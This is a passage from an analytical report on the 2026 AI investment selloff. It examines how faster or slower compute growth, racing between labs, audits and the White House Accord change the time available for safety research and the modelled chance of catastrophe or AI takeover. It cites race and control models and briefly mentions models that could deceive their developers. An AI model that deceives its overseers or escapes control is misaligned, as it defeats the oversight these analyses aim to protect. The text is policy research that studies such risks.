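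Some forecasts changed because of the election. *Tech stocks are suffering their biggest selloff since Covid* (Oreskovic, 2026) reports that Dan Ives, an analyst who is usually bullish on technology shares, now expects capex growth to peak in 2027 instead of 2028 or 2029. He still expects the large technology companies to spend more than $1 trillion in 2027.

### Permits, power and delay

The election is also a reason to doubt that the fall on November 5 was a test of optimism about AI. Voters had just backed candidates and ballot measures that would limit data centers. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put at risk about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028. Meta's president, Dina Powell McCormick, said every hyperscaler was now considering whether to build outside the United States. An investor could therefore have sold chip shares that day while expecting AI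 to advance as fast as before. One fund manager told Reuters that there was "no question" AI would be transformative in the long run, but that this did not justify the price of every AI share.

Limits on construction alone don't explain the fall. They would make capacity in finished data centers scarcer, so companies renting out chips there should have gained, but CoreWeave, which operates 51 data centers, fell 10%. Investors probably cared more about its need to borrow for new data centers than about the higher rents it might charge at existing ones.

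Power shortages can delay projects regardless of what anyone believes. Sterling cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centers will fall 32 gigawatts short through 2028, or 34% of the power they need. According to August emails obtained by Business Insider, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion of Nvidia equipment before it was ready to install it, with another $3 billion arriving each month. Amazon called this routine. When this happens, capex rises before the equipment can train a model.

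Some of the pressure on neoclouds comes from export policy. DIGITIMES's *中國客戶成放貸詛咒 雲端新勢力風光恐不再* (2026) reports that new American restrictions on Chinese companies' access to chips in Southeast Asian data centers have made it harder for neoclouds to get loans. Lenders are worried about whether the customers can legally use the chips, which has little to do with the future of AI.

It is risky to calculate an elasticity from the sell-off. Neocloud shares fell by about 50% and forecasts of neocloud spending by 40%, which would give an elasticity of 0.8. But interest rates, export rules and the election affected both share prices and forecasts, so the ratio doesn't measure how much spending depends on optimism.

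The hyperscalers' rising forecasts need similar caution. An increase from $5.3 trillion to $5.8 trillion is 9%, so if equipment prices also rose by 9%, the companies would get no extra compute. EconoTimes' *Cloud Providers' 2027 Capital Spending May Exceed $1.5 Trillion* (2026) reports that the research firm TrendForce expects larger budgets partly because of higher equipment costs.

Plans may also be slow to change. Jensen Huang of Nvidia said in August that customers secure land, power and buildings two to three years ahead. JPMorgan expects much of the money companies raise in 2027 to pay for projects in 2028. If investors did lose confidence in October 2026, the effect on construction might not be clear until 2028, when several banks already expect the slowdown.

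### Revenue as a check on beliefs

Revenue gives investors a reason to change their minds that doesn't depend on other investors' moods. Flat revenue at OpenAI is a worse sign than it may appear, because a company whose revenue triples every year should grow by about 20% in two months, so $50 billion should have become $60 billion. But two months is a short time, and OpenAI says it is growing rapidly.

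Changes in accounting can create false alarms. In September, many reports put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios later reported that this figure had counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. Comparing it with the $50 billion figure for November would suggest that OpenAI had lost more than a quarter of its revenue, but most or all of the difference comes from the accounting method.

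Growth may have slowed at labs other than OpenAI. The research firm SemiAnalysis cut its forecast of worldwide spending on AI chips in 2030 to $923 billion. EconoTimes' *SemiAnalysis Cuts 2030 AI Accelerator Spending Forecast to $923 Billion* (2026) gives three reasons: frontier labs are adding new revenue more slowly, financing is tighter, and 5.8 gigawatts of American data center capacity is late. Of these, only the slower revenue growth is evidence about demand for AI.

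CoreWeave's third-quarter revenue, by contrast, rose 168% from a year earlier to $3.66 billion. But its customers include OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta, so its revenue is partly the labs' spending on compute. It can keep growing for some time after the labs' own sales slow, especially when customers have signed multi-year contracts. The labs' sales to ordinary businesses and consumers are a better test of whether the optimism was justified.

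### Five indicators

A price correction leaves construction largely intact, while in a collapse companies stop adding capacity. The following indicators help tell them apart.

| Indicator | Price correction | Collapse in building | Latest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex guidance | Plans for 2027 exceed 2026 | Several hyperscalers plan to spend less | $720–740 billion for the four largest spenders in 2026 |
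| Cancelled leases and projects | Mainly weak borrowers and sites without power | Hyperscalers leave sites that have power and permits | At least 47 large projects delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, as of mid-October |
| Chip rental prices | Steady or rising | Falling faster than better chips can explain | CoreWeave's older chips up 30–50% in the third quarter |
| Credit spreads | High mainly for neoclouds | High for hyperscalers too | 12.7 percentage points for CoreWeave on November 5 |
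| Revenue per unit of compute | Steady or rising | Falls for several quarters | No published figure |

The count of 47 projects includes delays as well as cancellations, so the reasons for each one matter. Microsoft, for example, withdrew from Nscale's first British data center, where the grid may not deliver power until the 2030s. That withdrawal is weak evidence about Microsoft's view of AI. A hyperscaler paying to leave a finished, powered building would be much stronger evidence of lost confidence.

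Chip rents are the most useful of the five for separating weak demand from limits on construction. Rents fall if customers lose interest and rise if permits and power hold back new data centers, so the recent increases favor limits on construction as the explanation. Oracle also renewed expiring contracts at prices 20% higher and reported that its AI chips were in use 97.9% of the time. Both companies want to reassure investors, so independent rental prices would be better evidence. The increases are also small compared with the fall of about 70% since 2023 that *The Capex Cycle* cites for an earlier generation of chips. A rent that fell from $100 to $30 and then rose by half would be only $45.

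Analysts can estimate revenue per unit of compute from public figures. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and revenue of roughly $20 billion a year, or about $10.5 billion per gigawatt. If its capacity kept growing threefold a year in 2026, it would have reached about 4.3 gigawatts at the end of September and 5.2 at the end of November. With revenue flat at $50 billion, revenue per gigawatt would have fallen from $11.5 billion to $9.6 billion in those two months. Epoch AI puts the yearly cost at $7–13 billion per gigawatt, so OpenAI's revenue could be above or below its costs, depending on how long its chips last. The measure includes research compute, which may not earn money immediately, so it makes a lab that is investing heavily in research look worse.

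So far, high rents and rising hyperscaler forecasts point to a price correction, with a serious shortage of money at some neoclouds. The next important evidence is the hyperscalers' guidance for 2027, which they usually give with their results in late January and February. If several cut their plans while rents are falling, weak demand is the likely cause. If they cut while rents are still rising, the better explanation is that they can't get permits, power or financing.

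## Calculating how spending growth changes the time for safety work

If spending growth slows in 2028, as several banks expect, frontier labs will have less compute than they otherwise would, and dangerous capabilities should arrive later. The length of the delay depends on how progress responds to compute and on how hard the labs race each other. Several models of AI races are relevant, and with enough assumptions, one of them can be used to estimate how many months a change in compute growth would add or remove and how much it would change the risk.

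### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, which is capability minus safety, wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

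Suppose no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount d raises a team's chance of winning by d ÷ μ, and each win it takes from a rival is worth s × e. The cut also adds d to the chance of disaster in the one case in n where the team would have won anyway. Teams stop cutting when the two effects are equal, which gives

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

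The chance of disaster is 1 − s. Armstrong and colleagues also solved the model for teams that know their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. The table uses their formulas with μ = 2.

| Chance of disaster | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know every capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
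| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

In this model, more teams and more enmity between them both raise the risk, so a spending boom could do harm by paying for more teams. Knowing about rivals' progress also raises the risk, because a leader that sees a rival close behind cuts safety to stay ahead. But the teams choose only once, and the model includes neither compute nor time, so it can't be used to calculate how many months of safety work a spending boom would add or remove.

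### From compute to hazard

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, includes both. It covers a "takeoff period" that starts when AI fully automates software engineering and ends when AI outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. During this period, a lab's compute, K, doubles every six months, or grows fourfold a year. Capability, F, rises from 0 to 1 at a speed of

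speed of F = φ(F) × (x × K)^0.5.

Here x is the share of compute that goes to capability research. Because of the exponent, quadrupling research compute only doubles the speed. The term φ(F) is the productivity of research, which rises tenfold over the period as better AI does more of the work. With x at 50%, the whole period takes 18 months, with about 15 months for the first half of the capability scale and 3 for the second.

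Safety knowledge, S, grows by 0.086 a month when a lab puts 5% of its compute into safety research. It lowers the hazard, which is the chance per month that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet:

hazard = (h(F) + k(F) × speed of F) × e^(−S).

The first term, h, is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, so it accumulates each month. The second, k, is the danger of training a stronger model, so it accumulates with each gain in capability. A year of safety research adds 1.03 to S, which cuts the hazard at every later capability level to 36% of what it would have been. The total hazard over the whole period is H, and the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed H is 1.39, so the chance is 75%.

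These values are scenario assumptions. Gan took the 18 months, the 75% and the number of labs from *How to pace the US frontier* by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan chose most of the other values or fitted them to these targets. The growth of compute has some basis in data, since the compute used to train machine-learning models has doubled about every six months since the early 2010s. The productivity of safety research has no such basis, because nobody has measured it in units of hazard, as Gan (2026) points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*.

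### The value of a month

A lab that slows down has more safety knowledge when it reaches each capability level, but it also spends more months running dangerous models. Gan defines the value of a month as the net fall in H from one more month of delay. When labs put 50% of their compute into capability research, an extra month lowers H by about 10.8 percentage points through added knowledge and raises it by 2.6 through longer exposure. The value of a month is therefore 8.3 percentage points, allowing for rounding, which would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 73%.

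A racing lab accepts another month of delay only if

value of a month ≥ N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π.

There are N = 3 labs, and the discount rate r is 0.25% a month. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only its own loss, a third of the harm its speed does to the industry, so r is multiplied by 3. The second part comes from the contest for a commercial prize. Each month of head start improves a lab's odds against a rival by about κ = 7.5%, and the prize makes up π = 50% of the industry's total value. Adding the two parts gives 0.75% + 7.5% ≈ 8.3%.

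If a common rule sets the same research share for every lab, no lab gains a head start and the labs count all of the harm to the industry. They then accept delay until the value of a month falls to 0.25%.

| | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
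| Common rule, at most 12 months of delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule, no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The 69 months amount to a near-total pause in capability research. This would be best for the three labs jointly, but the calculation leaves out what customers lose by waiting and what foreign rivals might do meanwhile. The rule with a 12-month limit is probably a better guide to what governments would consider.

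One lab can't achieve much by itself. If one of the three cut its research share to 0.06%, the others would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 57%. That drop is about a quarter of the reduction from the common rule.

### Dividing the blame

Racing labs go faster than the common rule because they compete for a prize and because each ignores the harm its speed does to the others. How much of the extra risk each reason explains depends on which one is removed first.

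If the prize no longer depended on speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. Making each lab count all the harm it does would then lower it to 6%. In this order, the contest accounts for 91% of the total fall. In the opposite order, making labs count all the harm lowers the chance to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining fall to 6%, or 39% of the total. The shares differ because the two forces multiply. A lab that counts a third of the harm finds every gain from speed, including the gain from winning, three times as attractive. The share assigned to whichever force is removed first therefore includes the effect they produce together.

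| Contest's share of the gap | Full-speed risk of 75% | Full-speed risk of 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Contest removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two | 65% | 44% |

So the claim that competition causes most of the danger holds, on average, only if the danger is high to begin with. It also depends on Gan's starting assumption that racing labs put half of their compute into capability research, since Gan then set κ high enough to explain that share. If real labs would race that hard for other reasons, such as a belief that their own AI is safer than a rival's, the model overstates the prize's effect.

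### Slower and faster compute growth

In Gan's model, compute doubles every six months whatever investors believe, but the capability equation can also be used with other growth rates. The following figures are calculated from Gan's equations and do not appear in the paper.

With x fixed, research speeds up at a rate γ, which is half the growth rate of compute. Adding up the research done over a takeoff period of T months gives

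total research = (e^(γ × T) − 1) ÷ γ,

measured in months of work at the starting amount of compute. In the baseline, γ is 0.0578 a month and T is 18, so the total is 31.7. If compute stopped growing at the start, the same research would simply take 31.7 months. If the growth rate halved, γ would be 0.0289, and

T = ln(1 + 0.0289 × 31.7) ÷ 0.0289 ≈ 22.5 months.

The last column of the table comes from putting the slower or faster path into the hazard equation, with labs still using 50% of their compute for capability research and 5% for safety.

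| Growth of compute per year | Takeoff period | Time in the second half of the capability scale | Safety knowledge at the end | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eightfold | 15.2 months | 2.2 months | 1.31 | 78% |
| Fourfold (baseline) | 18.0 months | 2.9 months | 1.55 | 75% |
| Twofold | 22.5 months | 4.2 months | 1.94 | 71% |
| None | 31.7 months | 7.6 months | 2.73 | 63% |

With twofold growth, the extra 4.5 months add 0.39 to safety knowledge, which lowers the hazard of the final model by 32%. With no growth, the extra 13.7 months add 1.18 and lower it by 69%. The total risk falls much less because labs also spend longer with dangerous models, which cancels about 60% of the gain from added knowledge. If the extra months brought the same knowledge without added exposure, the chance of catastrophe would be 64% with twofold growth and 45% with none.

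Slower compute growth is therefore a poor substitute for a rule on research. Halving every lab's research share to 25% would lengthen the takeoff period to 22.1 months, almost the same delay as halving compute growth, but would lower the chance of catastrophe to 66%, compared with 71% for halving compute growth. Each month gained through the smaller share lowers H by about 7.5%, compared with 3.3% for slower compute growth. A smaller share slows research from the first day, so much of the delay comes while models are still fairly safe, whereas slower compute growth has most of its effect at the end, when each extra month is most dangerous.

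The AI Futures Project argues that time late in the takeoff period is the most valuable, because more capable AI can help with safety research and governance. This is a reason to doubt the ranking above, since Gan's baseline treats a month of safety research as equally productive at every capability level. If research became several times more productive near the end, the late months gained from slower compute growth could be worth more than the early ones.

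The whole benefit of slower growth depends on safety research working. If the research added no protection and the full-speed risk were still 75%, slower growth would only lengthen exposure, raising the chance of catastrophe to 81% with twofold growth and 91% with no growth.

Slower growth also leaves less compute for safety over the whole period, even though the period is longer. At a constant 5% share, labs would use 24% less with twofold growth and 48% less with no growth. In Gan's equations, learning depends on the share of compute, not the amount. If the amount matters, the extra months would add less knowledge than the table shows.

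Growth before the takeoff period also affects the time for safety work. If a boom had doubled labs' compute by the starting date, and fourfold growth followed, the period would shrink from 18 months to 14.4. It would also start perhaps one to four months earlier, according to the estimate derived from Whitfill and colleagues' formula.

Suppose that each dollar of capital spending buys 40% more compute every year and that labs keep a constant share of all compute. Spending then has to grow almost threefold a year for compute to grow fourfold. For compute to double each year, spending has to rise by 43% a year, close to the 40–50% that Bloomberg Intelligence and Goldman Sachs forecast for 2027. Compute would stop growing only if spending fell by 29% a year, while the most pessimistic forecast for 2028 is a fall of about 10%. On these assumptions, the twofold row describes a boom that continues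 as forecast, and the bottom row describes a crash that no forecaster in the previous section expects. Labs' compute could still grow faster than total compute if they took some from other users.

### Two ways optimism costs time

Optimism raises spending, which makes compute grow faster. It can also make labs think the prize is bigger, so that they put more of their compute into capability research. This second effect doesn't require new data centers, because it changes how labs use the chips they already have, whereas a bigger prize in the earlier investment contest raised their budgets.

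Gan's baseline prize is worth three times as much as a lab that survives without winning. With the value of a head start held fixed, changing the prize has these effects:

| Prize, compared with the value of a surviving lab | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| 3 times | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 9 times | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

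Most of the damage comes from the step between the first two rows, since labs that already use 50% of their compute for capability research can't add much more. If optimism also raised compute growth to eightfold a year while labs used 95% of their compute for capability research, the takeoff period would last 12.6 months and safety knowledge would reach only 1.09, compared with 1.55 in the baseline.

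The effect of optimism on the race depends on what people are optimistic about. If everyone comes to believe that all AI labs will be worth twice as much, the prize for winning and the value of a surviving lab both double. Their ratio stays the same, and so does the speed of the race in the model. Labs speed up when they believe that the winner will take most of the market, even if that belief is false. Overestimating the prize can therefore take away months of safety work for a gain that no lab ever receives. OECD evidence that leads last only a few months suggests that labs may be making this mistake.

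### When rivals can respond

In Gan's model, labs choose one research share and keep it. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, let two companies change speed at any time after seeing what the other has done. The safe level of capability rises steadily, at a fraction g of the companies' maximum speed. The companies face no hazard while both stay at or below that level, but once either goes above it, both face one that could end their profits for good. A company's profit grows at rate α as its own capability rises and shrinks at rate β as its rival's capability rises.

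If the hazard above the safe level is constant, the outcome depends on where it lies.

| Hazard | What self-interested companies do |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g) × (α − β) | Race |
| Between the two cutoffs | Race or keep pace with safety, depending on what each expects |
| Above (1 − g) × α | Can keep pace with safety, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium |

With α at 2, β at 1 and g at 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Between these cutoffs, the companies are in the same position as the cloud company and the chip maker in the earlier example. Each will hold back if it expects the other to, and both earn more when both hold back. But in one of Fudenberg and Koh's numerical examples, a leader earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit if it slows down and its rival never does, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. So the belief that a rival will race can be self-fulfilling.

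Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress favors restraint. Raising g to 0.9 lowers the cutoffs to 0.1 and 0.2, so companies would hold back at much smaller hazards. Their formulas also imply that a spending boom would discourage restraint. If it doubled the companies' maximum speed without speeding up safety progress, the cutoffs would rise to 1.5 and 3. Even if the pace of safety progress also doubled, they would rise to 1 and 2, because each month of racing would bring a larger gain for the same monthly hazard.

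Secrecy makes restraint harder. If companies see each other's models only at release, one of them can race undetected until then. With a six-month delay and g at 0.5, it would gain a lead equal to three months of full-speed development before its rival could react. Companies can't sustain restraint below the lower cutoff, however short the delay, but they can above the upper cutoff, however long it is. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), an earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, poor monitoring leads instead to a war of attrition, in which each company would stop if it knew the other had stopped.

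This is the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues found about information. In their model, each team chooses once, so a team that learns about a close rival can only cut safety. When two companies can respond to each other, information also lets each punish the other for speeding up, and that threat can keep both slow. Frontier labs release models every few months and watch each other closely, so the second case seems to fit them better, at least until one nears a decisive lead.

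### Deploying at an expected loss

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026), first posted in December 2025, models that final stage more pessimistically. It uses the theory of real options, in which the right to postpone an investment has value. A possible disaster is normally a reason to wait, but Tan argues that this reason disappears when the disaster would harm a company that waits as much as one that invests.

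In an example with invented numbers, two companies can each deploy a very powerful AI at a cost of $100 billion. It is safe with a probability of 80%, and a catastrophe would cost each company $1,000 billion. The first to deploy gets the whole value of a safe AI, V. Then

first company's payoff = 0.8 × V − 0.2 × 1,000 − 100,

second company's payoff = −0.2 × 1,000.

The expected cost of catastrophe, $200 billion, is in both lines, so it cancels out when a company compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever V is above $125 billion, but it is profitable only when V is above $375 billion. Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region". At a V of $200 billion, for example, the first company expects to lose $140 billion but deploys anyway, because it would expect to lose $200 billion by coming second. If a catastrophe cost each company $2,000 billion, the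 upper threshold would rise to $625 billion, which would widen the region, but companies would still go first whenever V was above $125 billion.

Optimistic investors who overestimate the value of advanced AI raise V past the lower threshold sooner, which leaves less time for safety research. A company's belief that it is more cautious than its rival also lowers the threshold. If the company thinks its own AI has an 80% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 70% chance, going first also seems to avoid $100 billion of expected harm. In the example, that covers the whole cost of deployment, so the lower threshold falls to zero.

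The cancellation depends on assuming that the rival will deploy if the company doesn't. If both waited, neither would lose anything at a V of $200 billion. Tan acknowledges that a model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in which companies choose before the race is under way, allows stable cooperation when the cost of a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first. Greater danger also encourages restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model, because a leader that slows down makes a disaster less likely. Tan's result applies more to the last weeks of a race than to the years before it.

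Sharing the prize would help even then. In the example, guaranteeing the second company 40% of V raises the threshold for going first from $125 billion to $625 billion, the level at which deployment becomes worthwhile for both companies together. A $2,000 billion penalty that only the deploying company pays would have the same effect, but no company could post that much in advance. Tan concludes that smaller penalties would still narrow the range.

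### The White House Accord

The main American agreement on AI safety, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, does not address the speed of the AI race. President Trump signed it on September 29, 2026, with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary deal on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by December 31 and set January dates for control standards and board reviews.

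Gan argues that the accord will not slow the labs. It doesn't limit the share of compute they spend on capability research or change any of the terms in the condition for accepting another month of delay. Each lab still gains as much from a head start as before. Making the same four layers of control compulsory would not change this. The rest of the government's policy may even speed the labs up. Trump backed a rapid expansion of data centers on the day of the signing, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

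But audits could lower the risk without adding any time for safety work. If they led every lab to raise its safety share from 5% to 25% of compute, the chance of catastrophe in Gan's model would fall from 75% to 54%. This is a bigger drop than stopping compute growth altogether would bring, even though the labs respond by raising their capability share from 50% to 75%. If audits instead made safety research 25% more productive, the risk would fall to 63% if labs kept the same speed. But labs would speed up a little because racing had become safer, and the risk would end at 66%. The accord doesn't require a 25% safety share, so these figures show what audits could do if they changed behavior a great deal.

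Auditors could also make a limit on speed easier to enforce later. The AI Futures Project proposes that outside auditors with the same access as employees estimate each company's risk, and that the government cap that risk at, say, 1% a month. In its example, this would reduce the chance of an AI takeover from 75% to about 40%. It warns that companies would press the auditors to find little risk, and that a badly run system could displace rules that are harder to manipulate, such as limits on compute use.

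The rules on what auditors can disclose may matter as much as their findings. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, labs can sustain restraint more easily when each can quickly learn what its rivals have built but not released. The accord does not require companies to publish audit results. If auditors regularly disclosed how capable each lab's unreleased models were, a lab could slow down with less fear that a rival was secretly pulling ahead.

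## Comparing how a continued boom and a bust would affect safety work

A lab has to supply the people, compute and time for its safety work, even if auditors check that work. When investors are generous, the lab can supply people and compute more easily, but it may have less time because rivals are also moving fast. Here, a boom means spending keeps growing about as fast as banks forecast for 2027, and a bust means the industry adds half as much computing power in a year as it did the year before.

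### How much compute and staff safety work gets

The best public figure for compute comes from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026), which estimates that safety work used 6% of AI research compute. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that the estimate covers a single week, July 13–20. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) reports that it relies on best-effort labels.

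Safety's share of all compute is smaller than its 6% share of R&D compute. Gan cites Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, which implies that paying customers accounted for at most 27% of its compute spending in the first half of 2026. If they used the full 27% and the rest went to R&D, safety work got 6% of 73%, or about 4.4% of the total. Free users and internal tools take some of that 73%, so the true figure is probably a little lower. By comparison, Yoshua Bengio and other prominent researchers argued in 2024 that safety and ethical use should get at least one-third of AI R&D spending.

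In a boom, safety researchers get more compute even if their share of spending stays small. Epoch AI cites testimony by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, that compute would cost the company $50 billion in 2026, three times its 2025 bill. If half of that goes to R&D and safety gets 6% of the R&D half, safety researchers have $1.5 billion of compute, up from $0.5 billion in 2025 at the same shares. But spending on capability research also triples, so safety work does not catch up.

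In a boom, a fixed amount of compute promised to safety work quickly becomes a smaller share of a company's total. In 2023, OpenAI pledged 20% of the compute it had secured so far, over four years, to controlling AI much smarter than people. If that meant a fifth of the 0.2 gigawatts it had at the end of 2023, the pledge came to 0.04 gigawatts, or 2% of what OpenAI had two years later.

Information about staff is much less complete. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* describes Google's plan to move a 90-person AI responsibility team from its DeepMind lab to global affairs. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, covers a Financial Times report that OpenAI in July disbanded the team assessing catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Barrett (2026), in *AI safety shake-up*, reports that safety researchers at OpenAI and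 Anthropic quit in February. None of these sources shows what share of staff work on safety, or whether it is rising.

Publications are a poor guide to how much of a lab's research is about safety. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* used a language model to classify 378 blog posts and papers by title. It found that safety's share fell at Anthropic and rose at OpenAI, but a reader pointed out that the count missed posts on Anthropic's separate alignment blog. Another reader noted that labs rarely publish the research that improves their best models, so nobody can work out safety's share from what they do publish.

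### Who gives up compute for safety

A lab that wants to do more safety research has to take compute from customers or from capability research. Gan compares these two options in a model of a single lab, with the same 18-month takeoff period and 75% chance of catastrophe as his model of racing labs. At full speed, the lab gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers.

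The value of customer services rises with the square root of the compute behind them. Cutting the customers' share from 45% to 35.2% therefore costs them 1 − √(35.2 ÷ 45) = 11.5% of that value over the takeoff period. Safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8%. Half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute and the other half grows with the square root of safety's share, so

learning speed = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(14.8 ÷ 5) = 1.36 times the old speed.

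Almost tripling the compute speeds up learning by only 36%, but that reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. Customers lose the same amount of service in each of the lower three rows below.

| Rule | Capability research | Safety | Customers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 50% | 5% | 45% | 75% |
| Customers pay, constant shares | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | 58% |
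| Customers pay, mostly early | 50% | 25.8%, then 5% | 24.2%, then 45% | 52% |
| Research pays, constant shares | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 55% |

Safety work does more good early because the knowledge protects against everything that comes later. It also takes less away from customers, since the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them at that stage. A more gradual schedule lowers the chance from 75% at full speed to 51%. If the chance at full speed were 25%, the same approach would lower it to 14%.

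The last row applies if customers couldn't use the compute that capability research no longer needs after the takeoff period. If they could, they would lose more from a late finish, and it would be better to take the compute from them now. The choice also depends on how much compute research already has. Taking 10 percentage points from a 50% research share slows research by 1 − √(40 ÷ 50) = 11%, while taking them from a 73% share slows it by 7%. Gan finds that once research has more than 64%, it should give up the compute regardless of how much customers could use later. Anthropic's accounts for early 2026 imply an upper bound of 73% on research's share, so the share was above 64% if research made up at least 88% of that 73%. In 2025, the upper bound was 62%, just below the threshold.

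This matters for a bust because weak demand leaves compute unused. If customers wanted only 35% of a lab's compute, the lab could give the other 10 points to safety without taking compute from customers. It could also use those points for capability research, as Amodei expects labs to do with compute they can't sell. In Gan's equations, that would shorten the takeoff period from 18 months to 17. A year of disappointing sales could therefore help or hurt safety, depending on how the lab uses the spare compute.

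A regulator could fix the shares before the bust and before anyone knows how well safety research works. Gan tested constant rules under 13 assumptions about safety research. In the ten where safety work doesn't also improve capability, a rule chosen in advance came within 0.28 percentage points of the best rule chosen with full knowledge. Where safety work does improve capability, the rule chosen in advance fell short of the best rule by as much as 5.9 points in one of his main cases.

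### What is known about release pressure

The claim that labs test their models for less time because they have to repay investors is plausible but lacks direct evidence. A good test would need data on how many days passed between the end of training and release for each model, and how many days outside testers had access to it.

However, AI companies have slowed down for safety in some documented cases. Gan quotes a passage from Anthropic's filing in which the company reports postponing some launches, and restricting access to some models at first, to give its safeguards time to catch up. Anthropic was trying to attract investors when it said this, and Gan gives no dates or lengths for the delays. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that OpenAI paused its largest reinforcement learning run in August after researchers rated GPT-6 Astra's hacking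 ability "Critical". Some business customers lost access in the middle of tasks, so the pause had a commercial cost.

Voss also reports that in February Anthropic weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities, because of commercial competition. The motive is harder to establish than the change, and a weaker policy doesn't prove that any particular model was tested less.

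*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) describes a more ambiguous case. In September, Amodei called on the industry to improve AI more slowly. At the time, Anthropic was preparing for what could be the largest share sale ever, and by METR's estimate it had doubled its own pace in a year. METR's researchers attribute much of the speedup to help from AI itself, so pressure from investors may not fully explain it.

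Faster progress can make testing less thorough even if no lab spends less time on it. Suppose a lab releases a model every four months and tests each one for 30 days. If its models start improving twice as fast, each release has twice as much new ability to check in the same 30 days. The lab would have to test for 60 days to be as thorough as before.

The need to repay investors probably matters most when a lab is short of cash. A two-month delay costs a lab two months of extra sales whether or not it has debts, so money already spent on chips is not in itself a reason to hurry. But suppose a lab has $6 billion and loses $1 billion a month until it releases a better model, so it can afford three more months of testing. If it has to repay $4 billion first and can't borrow more, the remaining $2 billion will cover only two months. By this reasoning, the pressure from debt would be worst early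 in a bust, and the pressure from rivals would be worst in a boom.

### When customers pay for accidents

Revenue can also give labs a reason to make their models safer. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. In one example, a travel agency's chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice about canceling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation. The agency will pay more for a model that makes fewer such mistakes, so the provider profits from safety even if it is never held responsible for an accident.

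In the model, the cost of accidents per sale is b ÷ n^β. Here n is the amount of safety training data, b measures how costly accidents are, and β measures how quickly more data reduces them. As long as the firms do some of the safety training themselves, they add data until the last unit costs as much as it saves:

n = (β × b × A ÷ λ)^(1 ÷ (1 + β)).

A is how much a firm's profit depends on its costs, and it grows in proportion to the market. λ is the price of data. The table uses an illustrative β of 0.5 and compares each quantity with its present level.

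| Size of the market | Safety training data | Accidents per sale | Total accidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.63 | 1.26 | 0.63 |
| Present | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Double | 1.59 | 0.79 | 1.59 |

A boom makes each use of AI safer, but people use it so much more that total accidents rise. A bust that halves the market makes each use less safe, but total accidents fall because people use AI much less.

Providers may still spend too little on safety because they share the benefit with their customers. Suppose the provider has half the bargaining power, customers pay by subscription and do some safety training of their own, and the provider's data improves customers' models in proportion to the square root of the amount of data. Under Tsoy's formulas, the provider then collects a quarter (0.5²) of the data that would be best for the industry. He suggests minimum safety levels, fines or subsidies to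 close the gap, but warns that overly strict rules could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's model covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophes. A travel agency can pay less for a chatbot that embarrasses it, but no customer can make a lab pay for a disaster that harms everyone. Higher sales should therefore lead labs to work on the failures customers notice, but they give labs much less reason to study whether a model would deceive its developers, unless that deception also causes ordinary failures.

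### What happens to the chips in a bust

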